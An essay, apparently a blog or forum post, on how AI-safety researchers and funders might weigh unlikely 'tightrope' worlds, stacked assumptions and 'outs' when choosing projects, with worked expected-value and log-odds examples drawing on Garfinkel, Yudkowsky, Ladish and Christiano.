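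Ben Garfinkel recommended something close to this in *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a May 2023 talk in London. He described a "bumper" scenario, named for the rails that cover a bowling lane's gutters, in which we avoid catastrophe whatever anyone does. In a "waterfall" scenario, nothing we do can prevent catastrophe. In a "tightrope" scenario, we can avoid it if we are careful. Worrying achieves little in the first two, so Garfinkel advised people who work on catastrophic AI risk to mostly "condition" on the tightrope scenario, even if it isn't very probable.

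Alexander Saeri wrote up the talk in *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, and Garfinkel judged the write-up essentially accurate. But Saeri used stronger wording, writing that people should mostly act as if they are on the tightrope "regardless of its probability", because their actions matter only there.

In probability points, the argument takes one line. If work gains nothing in bumper and waterfall worlds, then

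expected gain = credence in the tightrope × gain on the tightrope

Credence in the tightrope multiplies every project's value by the same factor, so it can't change their order. Saeri's "regardless" is therefore right for a funder ranking projects within a fixed alignment budget, but wrong for deciding how big that budget should be, which depends on how likely the tightrope is. A project that adds 10 points on the tightrope is worth 3 points to someone who gives it 30% credence and 0.01 points to someone who gives it 0.1%.

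Garfinkel treats the borders between these worlds as a matter of degree. He lists three kinds of protection that could end the danger: knowledge of how to test AI systems and make them safe, defences such as monitoring and reliable shutdown, and constraints such as licensing or limits on access to chips. More of one can partly make up for less of another. We are in a bumper world if weak constraints would be enough, and in a waterfall world if only extreme ones would be. In the earlier three-world example, a project that added one bit in every world got 87% of its gain in probability points from the intermediate world. Someone who ignored the other two worlds would undervalue that project only slightly, but would put no value on a project that helped only in the easy world.

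People can also put a world in the wrong category. Garfinkel's slides quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who recalled sitting in a New York restaurant and thinking about how far the damage from the Hiroshima bomb had reached. When he saw people building a bridge or a road, he thought they were crazy because the work was so useless, a feeling he later said he could no longer understand. Someone who has judged a world hopeless may not notice when it becomes possible to help there. If all their effort goes into a tightrope world with 5% credence, and a supposedly hopeless world with 10% credence turns out to be just as easy to influence, they have been neglecting the better target. It is therefore worth some effort to find out which worlds are really lost.

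### One convenient assumption after another

In the 2017 dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI, Amber makes a version of the tightrope argument. Coral has persuaded her that the drone company is almost certain to fail, so Amber wonders whether to assume that everything Coral says is false. If it is true, she will probably lose anyway, so any victory would come in a world where it is false. When Coral asks whether she says this often, Amber replies that she does whenever winning starts to look unlikely enough. Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in their life, for a single unlikely assumption, but she says that anyone who makes a habit of it will soon be planning for a world with almost no chance of being real.

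Suppose a researcher makes five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true. The chance that the researcher is planning for the real world is 30% after the first assumption, then falls to 9%, 2.7%, 0.81% and finally 0.24%. If the plan would raise the chance of survival by 50 percentage points when all five assumptions hold, it adds about 0.12 points overall, which is still nearly 10 million lives in expectation. But a researcher who has lost track of the assumptions thinks the plan adds 50 points, about 400 times the correct figure, and will turn down a dull project that would add half a point.

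The 0.24% figure depends on the five assumptions being independent, but they might share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easier than it looks. If it is, each assumption has a 90% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 15% chance. Each is still 30% likely overall, but the chance that all five hold is now 11.8%. Nearly all of that comes from the case where alignment is easier, which would help many other projects too.

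A small product of probabilities can also accurately describe a hard problem. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish distinguished comfortable improbabilities from things that must work for humanity to survive. He expected any workable plan to need several things to go right, and thought it reasonable to work on one of them even if the others probably wouldn't come together in time. If survival really needs five independent successes at 30% each, the chance of survival is 0.24%. Raising one of them to 60% doubles that chance, a gain of about one bit in log odds and 0.24 percentage points.

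Yudkowsky also objected in his 2022 post that an unexpected stroke of luck was possible, but much less likely to be the particular miracle somebody had bet on. He thought the worlds that survive are ones where people kept facing how bad things were, and so had the resources and clear heads to use whatever luck came.

He also thought people overrate their schemes. If a plan for aligning AI seemed certain to work, even to him, he would give it about a 50% chance in practice, and if it seemed 40% likely to work, he would give it no chance. These numbers are his impressions, and someone who applied the second one to every plan would have to give up on nearly all alignment research, including the patient kind he recommends.

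His last objection was that desperate schemes usually do harm. The people who invent them tend to dismiss counterarguments because they think we are all doomed otherwise. Such schemes also take money and people from work that could have made humanity better able to use good luck.

### Weighting a world and believing in it

A planner can weight an unlikely world by multiplying the gain there by the credence that it is real, then adding the result to the gains everywhere else. The planner can instead believe in that world, in effect setting its credence to 100% and planning from there. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended weighting, partly because it keeps the plausibility of a world separate from how much one could achieve in it.

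Coral's complaint about piled-up assumptions applies only to someone who believes them. Someone who weights worlds by probability can make five assumptions, or fifty, because each one lowers the weight. Yudkowsky wrote that if expected utility ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person would get to make exactly one. A limit like that might help people who don't keep track of the probabilities. For those who do, the product of the probabilities matters, because two assumptions at 50% each leave a more probable world than one at 1%.

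His point about chosen miracles amounts to advice about what credence to give them. Someone who weights worlds can accept it and assign any particular miracle a low probability. But weighting uses a person's estimates as they stand, so it doesn't correct for overestimating the miracle's probability or how well their plan would work. A researcher who is fond of a scheme will probably overestimate both.

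Harmful, desperate schemes mostly tempt people who assume that the world a scheme is designed for is real, because they have no reason to ask what it would do in other worlds. Someone who weights worlds by their probability has to ask, since the other worlds hold most of the probability, but can still overlook a harm that is hard to imagine in advance.

Someone who weights possible worlds can also decide when to stop. Suppose a card player values winning at $100 and going home early at $1. The player should resign once the chance of winning falls below 1%, but will never do so after assuming that the right card is coming.

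Garfinkel seems to have had weighting in mind. He put "condition" in quotation marks and kept reminding his audience that the tightrope might be improbable. He also suggested buying time, reducing competitive pressure, helping institutions decide more wisely and shortening the path to useful protections, none of which depends on one lucky fact about AI. He thought many protections would lower the risk even if they fell far short of removing it.

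Some people do go from working for a world to assuming it is real. In a LessWrong discussion, one writer said that, given the pace of AI progress, it was not unreasonable for people to start acting as if alignment is easy because we are doomed if it isn't, though the writer thought it a mistake in that case. A reader objected that this wasn't what had happened, and that they had concluded from how language models behave that we don't live in a world where alignment is hard. These are different reasons for doing the same work, and evidence affects them differently. If the reader's evidence turned out to be wrong, the reader should lower their credence that alignment is easy and perhaps change projects. Someone who is only acting as if alignment is easy never claimed to have evidence for it, and avoids error only as long as they remember that they have none.

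### A bet on one assumption or modest help in many worlds

Suppose the chance of survival is 10% whichever world we are in, and a funder can pay for one of two projects. The first would raise that chance by 20 percentage points, but only if AI systems keep reasoning in text that people can read until they become dangerous, which the funder thinks is 5% likely. The second would train researchers and add 2 points in a set of worlds to which the funder gives 40% credence in total. Neither project would change the chance of survival in any other world.

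The first project is worth 5% × 20 = 1.0 points and the second 40% × 2 = 0.8, so the funder should choose the bet on the unlikely assumption. Weighting doesn't forbid long shots. But the lead is small, and any one of Yudkowsky's objections could remove it:

| How the funder reckons | Named assumption | General project |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the assumption as true | 20 points | At most 2 points |
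| Gives it 5% credence | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Also allows a 50% chance that the plan fails anyway | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Instead, finds that it costs 0.3 points wherever the assumption is false | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Instead, notices a second assumption with a 30% chance | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A funder who believes the assumption thinks the first project is at least ten times as good as the general one, and wouldn't check the last three rows. A funder who weights the assumption by their credence in it can see that the general project is better if that credence is below 4%, or if the first project loses more than about 0.2 points in the other worlds.

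General projects can also achieve less than expected. Training researchers adds nothing if none of them works on a problem that matters, and failure is harder to notice in a vague plan than in one with a named assumption. If the second project's benefit is 1 point instead of 2, it is worth 0.4, and the long shot is then worth more in every row of the table except the last.

Counting in bits changes which project comes out ahead. Raising survival from 10% to 30% is a gain of 1.95 bits, and raising it from 10% to 12% is a gain of 0.30 bits. Averaged by credence, the named project scores 0.10 bits and the general one 0.12, although the named project scores higher in points. The order reverses because averaging log odds makes a pessimist risk-averse. This may sometimes protect a person who tends to overrate long shots, but it penalises long shots even when the estimates are sound, so it is better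 to correct the estimates themselves.

### Outs nobody knows about

Ladish's losing card player comes from *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a draw that could still win the game. A good player identifies the outs and plays so that drawing one would be enough to win. In Ladish's post, someone with no outs looks for some, which might mean searching for alignment methods, finding very talented people, or working on policies that would give people more time. It doesn't mean betting on a particular clever scheme.

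Joe Collman, replying to Ladish, thought the comparison with cards failed here because a card player knows what is left in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. A person who plays to the outs they can think of may ruin others without noticing. For example, many bad plans for buying time by delaying AI look sensible to someone who has tacitly assumed that nobody will come up with anything better. Collman also pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless people could cancel out the good done by the rest.

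Ladish agreed that this worry was legitimate, but thought that people prone to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He worried more that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. He said he knew of no outs, and was working on things that an out might require.

That is close to what Ladish's critics recommended. One said that if an out might be "the next few turns won't be as bad as I expect", playing for ordinary expected value beats nearly every attempt to play to outs. Another compared the plans they were most optimistic about to tidying a codebase when you don't know where the bugs are. A third worried that a hundred people each playing to a different out would often get in each other's way. They mostly disagreed with Ladish about what the phrase would encourage people to do.

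Another reader wrote that a drastic step might be worth a lot of pain if it improved our chances by 2%, but might not be if it improved them by 0.02%. A player who cares only about winning would take the step in both cases. Someone playing to their outs is tempted to ignore the size of the gain in probability points.

Christiano also liked log odds as a way to prepare for surprises. He thought people who say "if there's a chance, it has to be X" have often doomed themselves at the start. He preferred the fuzzier approach of working for each gain in log odds as it comes, without first assuming that enough will come.

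A simple model shows when he is right. Suppose a pessimist gives 99% credence to a world where the chance of survival is one in 100,000, and 1% to a pleasant surprise that raises that chance to 10%. The surprise could take any of 20 equally likely forms. A general project adds one bit to the log odds of survival whether or not a surprise occurs. A specialised project guarantees survival if one particular form of the surprise occurs, and otherwise does nothing.

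| Project | Gain in overall points |
|---|---|
| General, one bit in every world | 0.083 |
| Specialised, certain survival after one of 20 surprises | 0.045 |
| Three bits, but only if there is no surprise | 0.007 |

The general project is better, even though it only raises the chance of survival from 10% to 18% after a surprise, because it helps with all 20 kinds of surprise. The specialised project would be better if there were ten kinds or fewer. So Christiano's advice suits people who have little idea what good news would look like, and Ladish's suits people who have narrowed down the possibilities.

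A pessimist who counted only the bits gained in the world they expect would choose the last project, which gains three times as many bits as the general one but has less than a tenth of its value. Gaining bits helps people prepare for a surprise only if those bits still improve the odds after the surprise.

### Recent bets

Researchers who explained their choices in 2025 and 2026 used both kinds of reasoning. Garriga-Alonso, who left AI safety according to Transformer, reasoned as one would in a bumper world. Optimists can mistake a credence for a certainty as easily as pessimists can. If someone is 99% sure that current methods are enough, a project that would add 10 points in the other 1% of cases is still worth 0.1 points, or 8 million lives in expectation.

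Hubinger agrees with the optimists about easy worlds. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he wrote that if people can detect every form misalignment takes, he doesn't expect us to fail, though we should still make sure we don't. He looks beyond that case because he still gives substantial probability to harder ones, which doesn't require assuming that alignment is hard.

*FAQ*, an August 2026 post about whether artificial general intelligence will arrive too soon for "reprogenetics" to help, describes a more pessimistic bet. Reprogenetics here means using genetic technology to let parents have children with, among other things, a better chance of exceptional intelligence. The author thinks alignment is so hard that trying to solve it quickly offers little hope, and hopes that much cleverer people could solve it later or find another way to survive. The author advises readers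 to play to their outs, meaning to pursue whatever could still lead to success, and to avoid easy, incremental gains that don't improve the chance of overall success.

The author then counts the benefit in percentage points. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is

0.95^40 − 0.95^50 = 5.2%

Saving the world in year 40 instead of year 50 would therefore cut the risk by about 5 points. With a 10% chance each year, the gain is about 1 point. These estimates assume that the amplified people would certainly succeed. If they had a 20% chance of success, the gains would be about 1 point and 0.2 points. They also depend heavily on timelines. At 30% a year, the original calculation gives less than one microdoom.

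The *FAQ* does better than most arguments of this kind at separating the choice to work for a world from the belief that it is real. It concedes that the project is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, and argues separately, from the evidence, that nobody should be very confident that it will. Anyone who has chosen a slow project has a motive to believe in long timelines, so it helps that readers can reject the argument about timelines and redo the calculation with their own figures.

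Funders may be less careful. One advocate of the idea says that several have declined to fund it because AGI is coming too soon for it to matter, though the account is second-hand and names none of them. The advocate's complaint is sound, because "too soon to matter" doesn't distinguish a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years from a 40% chance. The project could matter in 10% of possible worlds in the first case and 60% in the second, which makes it six times as valuable in the second.

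Another LessWrong writer tried to list the bets implied by their own work. Their main hope depends on a half-hearted worldwide pause that adds a few years, a great deal of alignment research done quickly, and governments able to make delicate decisions about powerful AI. They also consider worlds with no pause, worlds with a very long pause, and worlds where there is never a point at which anyone can say that alignment is solved. A reader replied that there may well be no pause, and that more people besides Redwood Research should be preparing for that. The list has no probabilities yet, but writing down the three conditions lets someone start estimating the probability that all of them hold.
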